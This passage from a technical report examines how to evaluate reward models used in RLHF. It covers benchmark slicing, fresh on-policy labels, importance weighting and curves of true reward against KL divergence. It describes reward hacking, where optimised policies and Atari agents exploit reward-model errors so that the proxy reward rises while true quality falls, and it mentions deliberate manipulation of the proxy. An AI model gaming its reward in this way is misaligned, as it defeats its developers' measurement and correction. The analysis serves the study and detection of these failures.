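The responses in a public benchmark may look nothing like the reward model's training data. Misranking them is evidence of in-distribution error only if the training comparisons include similar prompts and responses.

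### Looking inside the average

Slicing means computing accuracy separately for pairs that share a feature. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built around such slices. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five domains, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring some correct answers to others. The overall score gives each domain equal weight.

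Averages on this benchmark conceal large differences. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the leading reward models, scores 75.3 overall, with 96.9 on safety but only 37.5 on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from the same starting model on two different preference datasets. The best models from each dataset had similar overall scores, 63.5 and 66.7, but the first was 11 points better at recognising factual errors, and the second was 22 points better at recognising answers that stay on topic.

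Developers who suspect a particular fault can define their own slices. For format, they can compare a plain answer with one full of headings and bullet points. For agreement with the user, they can take prompts in which the user states a false belief and compare an answer that endorses it with one that corrects it. For length, the obvious method can mislead. It is to compute accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one won, and to treat a large difference as a sign of bias towards length.

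Suppose that raters choose the longer response in 65% of pairs, and that nothing else helps to predict their choices. The most accurate reward model then always favours the longer response. Its accuracy is 100% on pairs where the longer response won and 0% on pairs where the shorter one did, although it has learned the raters' preferences exactly. The noisy labels determine which group a pair falls into, so the difference in accuracy between the groups mixes bias with noise.

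Predicted probabilities avoid the problem. On average, this reward model should give the longer response a 65% chance of winning. If it gives 80%, it relies on length more than the raters did, provided it is not equally overconfident about everything else. If it gives 65% and a careful check finds that the shorter responses were often better, it has reproduced a fault in the labels. Calibration within a slice of the test set is therefore more informative about bias than calibration over the whole set, where overestimates on one kind of pair can cancel underestimates on another.

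Features also tend to occur together: longer answers may contain more facts, and answers that agree with the user may be more polite. A comparison tests a single feature better when the two responses differ in little else. Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each precise-instruction prompt from the same model, to keep general quality roughly constant while only one response obeyed the instruction. Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries were similarly controlled, because each stayed close to its original.

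Slices are small, and testing enough of them will turn up apparent faults by chance. An accuracy of 50% on 40 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 35% to 65%. If 20 independent slices have no fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look faulty at the usual 5% threshold. A fault found this way therefore needs confirmation on fresh pairs. Even so, weak spots deserve more attention than the average does, because *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the resulting language model's performance better than average ones do.

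### Agreement across prompts and choice within a prompt

Some evaluations replace pairwise accuracy with the correlation between scores and human ratings over all prompts and responses together. This can make the scores look much better than they are. The evidence comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which tested GPT-5 as a judge that rated each response from 0 to 100. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each prompt.

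The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference ratings was 0.47, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Most of the variation in both sets of ratings was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference). The judge's scores largely reflected which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. When the judge chose the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of a perfect selector's improvement over random choice. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

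Part of the loss came from the judge's coarse scale, which used only about 20 different values and gave tied scores to two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. This judge was a prompted language model, and a trained reward model with continuous scores would seldom produce ties. But differences between prompts can raise any scorer's results when the evaluation pools prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) accordingly counts only the error that varies between responses to the same prompt as exploitable by best-of-n.

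Easy pairs can inflate pairwise accuracy, although differences between prompts cannot. Suppose half the pairs in a test set compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the other half compare two answers from the same model. A reward model that is right on 95% of the first half and 55% of the second has an accuracy of 75%. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning use the reward model to compare answers from a single policy, where it is barely better than guessing.

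### Does accuracy predict what happens to the policy?

If held-out accuracy measured everything that matters, optimising against two equally accurate reward models would give equally good policies. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models, each trained on a copy of the same preference dataset with a different proportion of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

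Higher accuracy went with better outcomes, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. With one gold model, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, whereas with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Randomly reversed labels are also a crude substitute for the systematic mistakes of real raters, so these correlations may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

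A simple model shows what accuracy would have to assume in order to be sufficient. Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let d be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. Then a response whose proxy reward is 1 point above average has a true reward d points above average, in expectation. Wen and colleagues solved the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it directly:

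accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d)/π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, and 90% to d = 0.90. Under this model, which assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the response's quality, selection on the proxy always raises the expected true reward, at a rate determined entirely by accuracy. Wen and colleagues found outliers from the predicted relation. A proxy that gives its highest scores to terrible answers violates the independence assumption, and such answers may be too rare to affect accuracy.

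Testing the reward model on responses from the policy's own starting model lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a preferred response near the top of the gold model's ranking and a rejected one in the middle, probably because PPO moves the policy towards highly rated responses. For best-of-n, pairs with a preferred response from the middle and a rejected one from lower down worked better.

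Calibration error barely correlated with the outcome (rank correlations were 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). This is unsurprising for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they could not be used to measure the harm that badly scaled scores do when developers have chosen the penalty's weight, β, for a different scale.

*RewardBench 2* covers a wider range of reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 of them to choose among 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. They also trained the same language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks.

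| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Tasks, best of 16 | Tasks, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched to the policy, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

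The two task columns cover different tasks, so they are comparable only from row to row. The nine strong matched reward models differed by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but by at most 1.2 points after PPO. The reward model with the best PPO result, 60.7, had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The benchmark did identify the three weak reward models, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences.

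Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" if it was built from a model of the same lineage as the policy, and "off-policy" otherwise. Their use of the term differs from on-policy evaluation, which tests a reward model on fresh labels for the policy's own responses. In their results, they group the reward models trained on different prompts with the off-policy ones. The three reward models in the third row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but was trained differently afterwards. They had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses, but PPO with these reward models improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

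The reward models ranked the starting policy's outputs well, yet training against them failed. This is consistent with optimisation-induced divergence, but the task scores alone cannot establish it. The policy was probably exploiting errors if the proxy reward rose while the task scores stayed flat, but if the proxy reward stayed flat too, training made little progress. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which is a sensible way to compare reward models but hides any later decline caused by overoptimisation. The nine matched reward models led to similar peaks, but performance after those peaks may have differed.

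Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick et al., 2024) has one part based on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and another based on correct and incorrect answers to established tests such as MATH. When Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on it, the three built on a different model scored 63.7 to 64.6 on the correctness part, while the nine strong matched ones scored 57.5 to 61.6.

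### Errors that training ignores

One reason for the loose connection is that accuracy counts every misranking equally, whatever its effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse these effects for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response y has its own adjustable parameter, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the logit changes at the rate

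π(y) · (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward of the policy).

A response that scores below average becomes less probable, and its exact score makes little difference. Shang and colleagues class an error in such a score as benign, unless the response was actually the best one available. Errors on very improbable responses are also benign, because the factor π(y), the response's probability, makes their influence tiny.

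The second claim is consistent with the earlier example, in which a response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 took over the policy. That example gave the optimal policy under a KL penalty, however long it takes to reach. Under the gradient rule, the logit of padded answers initially rises about 1,200 times as fast as the exploit's, because padded answers are so much more common. The theorem covers only a limited training time, and longer training requires a smaller initial probability, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run can still matter in a long one.

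A reward model makes a harmful error when it gives a bad response the highest score. Giving a middling score to a bad but common response can also be harmful, because it can delay training even if the best response still scores higher. The policy moves to the common response first and then learns very slowly about anything else.

The same mechanism can make an error beneficial. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, a policy trained on the true reward concentrated on it and stalled. A policy trained on a proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 went directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay this error avoids can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough.

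They used the theory to construct a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a misranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. In experiments with four small language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that increase stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on examples from the set used for policy training predicted the increase markedly better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which suggests that the benchmark covers too few of the relevant prompts and responses.

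Ordinary accuracy remains the right measure of in-distribution error for diagnosis, because it counts misrankings that harm-aware accuracy does not penalise. These are still errors, and they may become harmful with a different policy or with best-of-n sampling.

A reward model can also have perfect accuracy and barely improve the policy. According to Shang and colleagues' summary, Razin and colleagues (2025) showed that policy-gradient training slows down when the reward model's scores for a policy's responses vary too little. The size of the scores also affects the optimal policy under a fixed KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives a better and a worse answer equally often. One reward model always scores the better answer higher, but only by 0.01. Another scores the better answer 1 point higher on 90% of prompts and 1 point lower on the rest. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the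 better answer 52.5% of the time with the first reward model and 90% of the time with the second. The problem would show up in the validation loss, because the first reward model's loss is 0.688, almost the same as that of a coin toss.

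## What do fresh labels on the policy's own outputs add?

On-policy evaluation measures the reward model's performance on the responses that a policy learns to write during optimisation, which held-out comparisons do not cover. Developers sample responses from the policy, ask people to compare them, and count how often the reward model agrees. A single count is not enough to tell when an error arose, so developers track how the reward model's performance changes from the training comparisons to the starting policy, and then from one checkpoint to the next.

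### The basic design

The developers freeze the reward model and choose prompts that neither it nor the policy has trained on. For each prompt, they sample a pair of responses from each of the source of the training comparisons, the starting policy and several saved checkpoints. If they cannot sample from the original source because it is somebody else's model, they can relabel held-out comparisons instead, though a difference in prompts may then affect the result.

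Labellers judge all the pairs in shuffled order under the same instructions, without seeing the scores or knowing which model wrote which response. The training pairs need new labels too, because a change of labellers can look like a failure of the reward model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games with a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised the character's death, which does not lower the game's score. Checking the reward model against that score would therefore show errors even on familiar clips.

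The labels yield two measures. Accuracy on pairs from a single source shows how well the reward model ranks that source's responses. The *signed error* uses pairs in which a checkpoint's response competes with a starting-policy response to the same prompt:

signed error = predicted share of wins for the checkpoint − share of wins that labellers give it.

The predicted share is the average of σ(score difference), after rescaling the scores so that the predictions are calibrated on pairs from the starting policy. If the reward model predicts that the checkpoint wins 80% of comparisons and labellers prefer it in 55%, the signed error is 25 percentage points. The signed error is zero by symmetry for the starting policy, however inaccurate the reward model is, so it reflects only the growth of the gap, g(π) − g(π0), which is the average difference in error between a response from the checkpoint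 and one from the starting policy.

The invented accuracies below assume that labellers agree with one another equally often on every set of pairs.

| Training pairs | Starting policy | Late checkpoint | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 58% | In-distribution error |
| 72% | 58% | 58% | Mismatch between the comparisons and the starting policy |
| 72% | 72% | 58% | Optimisation-induced divergence |

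The signed error may grow in all three cases, because optimisation can also make an existing fault more common. Determining when the fault first appeared therefore requires the accuracies on the training and starting-policy pairs.

Accuracy on a policy's own pairs can also fail to reveal a fault that nearly all its responses share. In the earlier example with good, padded and exploitative answers, the reward model misranks 42% of pairs from the starting policy and 54% at t = 1. At t = 1.5, the average true reward has fallen to −4.1, but the reward model misranks only 27% of pairs because most contain two exploits. Pairing these late answers with starting-policy answers exposes the fault, because in 90% of those pairs the late answer is worse but the reward model scores it higher.

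### Harder pairs can look like a worse reward model

The assumption of equal agreement often fails in a real training run. Optimisation narrows the range of responses the policy produces, so two samples from a late checkpoint tend to be more alike than two from the starting policy. Labellers then find fewer real differences and choose more arbitrarily, which lowers any judge's measured accuracy even if the judge itself is no worse.

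Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement among their researchers varied with the kind of pair being compared. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from the supervised baseline and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both were high-temperature samples (drawn with more randomness) from one policy trained by reinforcement learning. This contrast probably overstates the effect of optimisation, because a model's summary and a person's differ in more obvious ways than two summaries from any single model.

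Suppose a reward model's accuracy falls from 72% on pairs from the starting policy to 58% on pairs from a late checkpoint. Agreement between labellers might also fall, from 75% to 62%, or it might stay at 75%.

A normal model of the errors shows how different the two cases are. Let the true differences between responses, the labellers' errors and the reward model's errors all be independent and normally distributed. Two such noisy readings of the same difference, with correlation ρ, then favour the same response with probability

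½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If the labellers are as careful as before, a fall in their agreement from 75% to 62% implies that the variance of the true differences has shrunk to about a quarter of its former size. The agreement of a reward model with the labels would then fall from 72% to 59.7% even if its errors had not changed. The greater difficulty of the comparisons therefore explains about 12 of the 14 points the reward model lost, and the remaining 2 are too few to support a diagnosis without several thousand labelled pairs.

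If agreement stays at 75%, difficulty explains none of the fall, and the reward model has failed on the new outputs. To produce the fall, the variance of its errors would have to be about 14 times as large on the new responses as on the old ones. With 300 pairs from each policy, a fall of 14 points is 3.6 standard errors, so that many pairs are normally enough to detect the failure.

Agreement alone can be misleading, however, when the mixture of easy and hard pairs changes. If labellers agree 75% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, and if they agree 62% of the time, it could be anywhere from 62% to 74%. Suppose labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on each of the starting policy's pairs, and the late pairs are all equally hard. The ceiling then falls only from 75% to 74%, even though agreement has dropped by 13 points. Collecting several labels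 per pair narrows the range, as before, and also makes the labels more reliable. On pairs that several of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had judged, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Low accuracy on new material does not necessarily mean the reward model has failed. In their test on news articles, the larger reward model, trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries. The labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%, so disagreement among labellers accounts for most of the model's gap from 100%.

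Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. If people agree with each other on about 65% of such pairs, the highest agreement a reward model could reach is between 65% and 77%. The reward models were therefore 3 to 15 points below the maximum, which could be excellent or mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. Its agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on pairs from the supervised models to about 50% on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. That policy had not been optimised against ROUGE, so a judge can lose accuracy on a new policy's outputs without being exploited.

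### Two controls for difficulty

One control is to match pairs on true margin, the real difference in quality between the two responses. With a gold reward model, researchers can calculate the margin from the gold scores and compare accuracy on starting-policy and late-checkpoint pairs with the same margin. If people label the pairs, researchers have to infer the margin from votes, for example by comparing only pairs on which five labellers split four to one.

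Matching on votes is imperfect because a lopsided vote can be luck. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's pairs and 80% of the late checkpoint's are coin tosses, meaning that each labeller is equally likely to pick either response. Suppose also that labellers are unanimous on the rest. Five labellers agree on a coin toss one time in 16, so coin tosses make up 1.5% of the starting policy's unanimous pairs but 20% of the late checkpoint's. A reward model that is always right on clear pairs would score 99% on the first matched set and 90% on the second, although its quality is the same on both. Measuring agreement among a separate group of labellers on the matched pairs would reveal the remaining difference in difficulty.

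The other control is to compare optimised outputs with starting-policy outputs or fixed reference answers, so that the similarity among late outputs no longer makes the comparisons harder. But accuracy is a poor statistic for these pairs. If the optimised response is better 80% of the time, a reward model that always scores it higher is 80% accurate, even if its scores don't identify the 20% that are worse. The signed error avoids this problem because it compares predicted and actual win rates. Blinding is also less reliable, since labellers may recognise the optimised policy's style after a few dozen pairs.

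Accuracy below 50% needs no control for difficulty, because difficulty alone can push accuracy towards 50% but not below it. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to the responses that labellers reject, it has learned something wrong about those responses.

### Human ratings of optimised outputs

Stiennon and colleagues got a similar result with human judges. They optimised a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient β to control how far each policy moved from its starting point, up to about 250 nats. Labellers compared samples from each policy with human-written summaries of the same posts. Lightly optimised policies produced better summaries than the starting policy. With more optimisation, human preference fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

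Because the reference summaries were fixed, growing similarity among the policy's samples could not have produced the divergence, so this is strong evidence that it was real. The early improvement also rules out a reward model that was wrong about everything from the start. The ratings don't show whether the fault that eventually dominated was already detectable in the starting policy's summaries. Finding out would require identifying the fault in the late summaries and checking whether the reward model misranks ordinary summaries that share it.

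Large developers have treated on-policy labels mainly as training data. In *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of responses from the latest chat models, because they expected the reward model's accuracy to degrade quickly without fresh data. This gives the diagnosis only limited support, since refreshing the data prevents the failure without measuring it. Testing each old reward model on the next batch before retraining would have measured it with almost no extra work. The batches also illustrate the difficulty confound, because as the chat models improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as negligibly different or said that they were unsure.

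### Labels that cost nothing

When a program can compute the true reward, researchers can check every output of every checkpoint. Ibarz and colleagues did this with nine Atari games. Their reward model scored what was on the screen and learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, the labels were correct by construction because a program compared the clips by the game's real score, which the agent never received. The largest set of labels had 6,800 comparisons, 500 collected at the start and the rest as the agent improved.

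They reasoned that when a program supplies the labels, an agent can play poorly only because the reward model fits the comparisons badly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the annotator may also mislabel comparisons or want something other than what the game scores. To test the fit, they plotted learned reward against true reward on the play of successfully trained agents. In most games the points lay close to a straight line, so they ruled out a poor fit.

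Then they froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained as they learned, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The learned reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces one of the plots showing this as an example of an agent gaming its reward model.

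This is close to a clean case of optimisation-induced divergence. The labels contained no human error, and the same kind of reward model had guided a successful agent when training of the reward model continued. The result also suggests that distance from the starting policy is not all that matters. The frozen reward model had learned from clips of an entire training run, including play by a strong agent. The new agent failed because it reached different states, some of which may have come early in its training. A reward model that is accurate on one optimised policy's outputs may therefore be unreliable on another's.

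Leike and colleagues similarly conclude that the reward model should be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it can encourage good behaviour the agent has not tried and discourage bad behaviour before the agent tries it. Labels on the policy's outputs can show only whether the reward model works for responses the policy already produces, and a later checkpoint may produce others.

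Answer keys in mathematics are a similar source of free labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with rewards from a much larger model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated this judge on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then froze it. They checked all 25,600 responses sampled during training against an answer key but did not use the results in the reward. The judge's average calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a judge that used the same model but read its answer from the next-token probabilities. The difference between reward and correctness stayed stable, and accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%.

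The run lasted only 100 steps, so it provides little evidence about strong optimisation, and the researchers were testing their own company's reward model. A second experiment is more useful for diagnosis. On 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward model may have become less accurate on the policy's outputs during optimisation, or the choice of problems may have produced the gap without any change in the policy. Even a judge that is calibrated over all problems will look overconfident on a set chosen for the policy's failures, unless its probabilities reflect the greater difficulty of those problems. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to measure the judge's error on the starting policy's answers to the same 1,758 problems.

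### Weighting old labels

Most developers have neither a game score nor an answer key, so they need fresh labels. Labelling 300 pairs from each of four sources three times takes 3,600 judgements, and each further checkpoint adds 900. Ackermann and colleagues show how existing labels can replace some of these new judgements.

They treat overoptimisation as *covariate shift*, the standard statistical term for a situation in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. People would judge a given pair of responses the same way before and after training, but the policy produces different pairs. The shift matters because of their assumption, mentioned earlier, that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy, and θ*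 those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy π. By definition,

L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*),

where L_π is the expected loss on pairs from π. The two sides are equal when π is the starting policy and generally differ once it has moved.

Their remedy, as noted earlier, is to reweight the old comparisons. A comparison between responses y1 and y2 gets the weight

w = [π(y1|x) · π(y2|x)] / [π0(y1|x) · π0(y2|x)].

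The same weights can serve as a diagnostic. Let m be 1 for each held-out comparison that the reward model misranks and 0 for the others. Then

estimated misranking rate on π = Σ w·m / Σ w.

This only requires computing some probabilities. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, calculating the weights took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs, in a process that took nearly 11 hours. But the calculation needs the probability of each old response under the model that wrote it. Developers who use a public preference dataset often lack that model, and a human-written response has no such probability.

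Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple experiment. A response is a point in a square, the true reward is a known function with many peaks, and the starting policy is a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to copy the function. They tracked how often it ranked pairs from the current policy in the same order as the true reward. This accuracy started out good but declined quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose and then fell. They then retrained the reward model on the old comparisons with the new weights after every 200,000 samples. Each retrained model was accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, whereas ordinary training stalled.

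The pairs may also have become harder to rank here, since the true rewards of neighbouring points differ less. But a retrained network of the same size ranked them well, so difficulty cannot explain the whole decline.

### When the weights fail

The simple experiment works because the starting policy covers the whole square. Language models cover the space of possible texts far more thinly, so the estimate is less precise. A weighted average of N comparisons is about as precise as an ordinary average of N/E[w²] comparisons. For pairs of responses to one prompt, E[w²] is the square of the coverage coefficient C(π). In the example with padding and exploits, 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 8,600 ordinary ones at t = 0.5. At t = 1, where C is 404, they are equivalent to less than a tenth of one comparison.

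Since C is at least e^KL, the limit is reached at a small divergence. At 2 nats, 10,000 comparisons are worth at most 183, and at 5 nats they are worth less than one. The estimate is therefore most useful for lightly optimised policies.

A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the sample lacks the relevant responses. Suppose that 10,000 held-out comparisons include no exploits, which is the most likely case. At t = 1 the weighted estimate of the misranking rate is then about 49%, but the true rate is 54%. The estimate still looks precise, because the exploits, which have huge weights, are missing from the sample, and the good and padded answers all have moderate weights. Computing E[w²] from the sample therefore gives an effective sample size of about 8,900.

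The average weight is a partial check, since it should be 1. Here it is 0.88, and the missing 0.12 is the share of the new policy's pairs that contain an exploit. The check is much less helpful for long texts. Almost every exact text an optimised policy writes is absent from the old data, so the average weight in a sample tends to be close to zero whether the policy has found an exploit or only changed its phrasing.

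### The language-model results

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues kept the weights manageable by replacing the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the old probability and 10% of the new one, then raising the resulting ratio to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become e^100 times less probable still has a weight of 0.90, so the comparisons counted almost equally.

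They used Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward model, both to label about 278,000 pairs of responses from each starting policy and to judge the final results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the policy's response beat the reference response. "One correction" means they retrained the reward model once during training, and "two corrections" means they retrained it twice.

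| Task and policy | Starting policy | Standard RLHF | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

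The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The method beat standard RLHF in every row, by much more on summaries than on chat. It also beat standard RLHF when GPT-4.1 nano supplied and judged the preferences instead of the gold model, with a win rate of 70.4% after two corrections, compared with 57.0% for standard training.

Most of the gain may have come from another part of the method, a change to the KL penalty. After each correction, the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two, so about 8 of the 12 points gained did not require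 retraining the reward model. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but did not match the full method.

The strength of the weighting made no consistent difference either. Without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 led to win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all well above the 64.4% of standard training in that set of runs. If covariate shift were the main problem, weights that barely correct it should do worse than stronger ones, unless noise from the stronger weights cancelled the benefit. The experiments lack the most informative control, a reward model retrained with equal weights. A fresh model trained on the same comparisons has somewhat different errors, so switching to it could interrupt an exploit even if the weights contributed nothing.

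Win rates alone can't show whether the correction repaired the reward model's judgement of the new responses or whether the policy improved for some other reason. Measuring the accuracy of both the original and the corrected reward model on pairs of the current policy's responses would help distinguish the two. Accuracy on such pairs appears only in the two-dimensional experiment, although the gold model could have labelled them for the language models without any human work.

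## What does the curve of true reward against KL divergence show?

Researchers can use a gold reward model to score the output of every policy in a run, then plot average true reward against KL divergence to see where it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues established the usual form of this test. They also proposed that the shape of the curve separates two losses, one present from the first step of optimisation and one that grows as the policy moves away from familiar responses. If they are right, a developer could fit the curve to tell which of the two had occurred.

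### How the curves were measured

In the gold-model experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. Every reward scale starts at zero, and the gold scores have a variance of one, so a true reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This pattern appears in averages over many prompts, but the results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. If the true reward improves quickly on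 some prompts and declines slowly on others, the average can rise and then fall even though no single prompt follows that pattern.

Gao and colleagues used the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, as their measure of distance. (In the discussion of held-out accuracy, d stood for a share of variance.) They fitted one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

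R is the true reward, and α and β are fitted coefficients. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and did not derive them from a theory. But they chose the first one using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, but a variant with a finite slope extrapolated substantially worse.

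The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β), with a true reward of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a true reward of β·exp(α/β − 1).

With best-of-n, true reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked. With reinforcement learning, it does so at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at its peak.

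### Noise and unfamiliar responses

The proposed reading borrows from a taxonomy of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If the true reward and the noise are normal and independent, the true reward still rises by a fixed fraction of the increase in proxy reward, as described earlier. In *extremal Goodhart*, the relation between proxy and true reward weakens or reverses outside the training distribution, as in the example of a reward model that has learned that longer is always better.

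Gao and colleagues observed that the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as the effect of regressional Goodhart. The true reward eventually fell, which independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain, and they expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of β. In this report's terms, the shortfall of α below the proxy's slope would roughly correspond to in-distribution error, and β to optimisation-induced divergence.

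The taxonomy has two further categories. In *causal Goodhart*, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves. In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this.

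For example, this reading would distinguish between two invented best-of-n curves, one with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and the other with α = 0.4 and β = 0.05.

| KL (nats) | d | Approximate n | True reward, first curve | True reward, second curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
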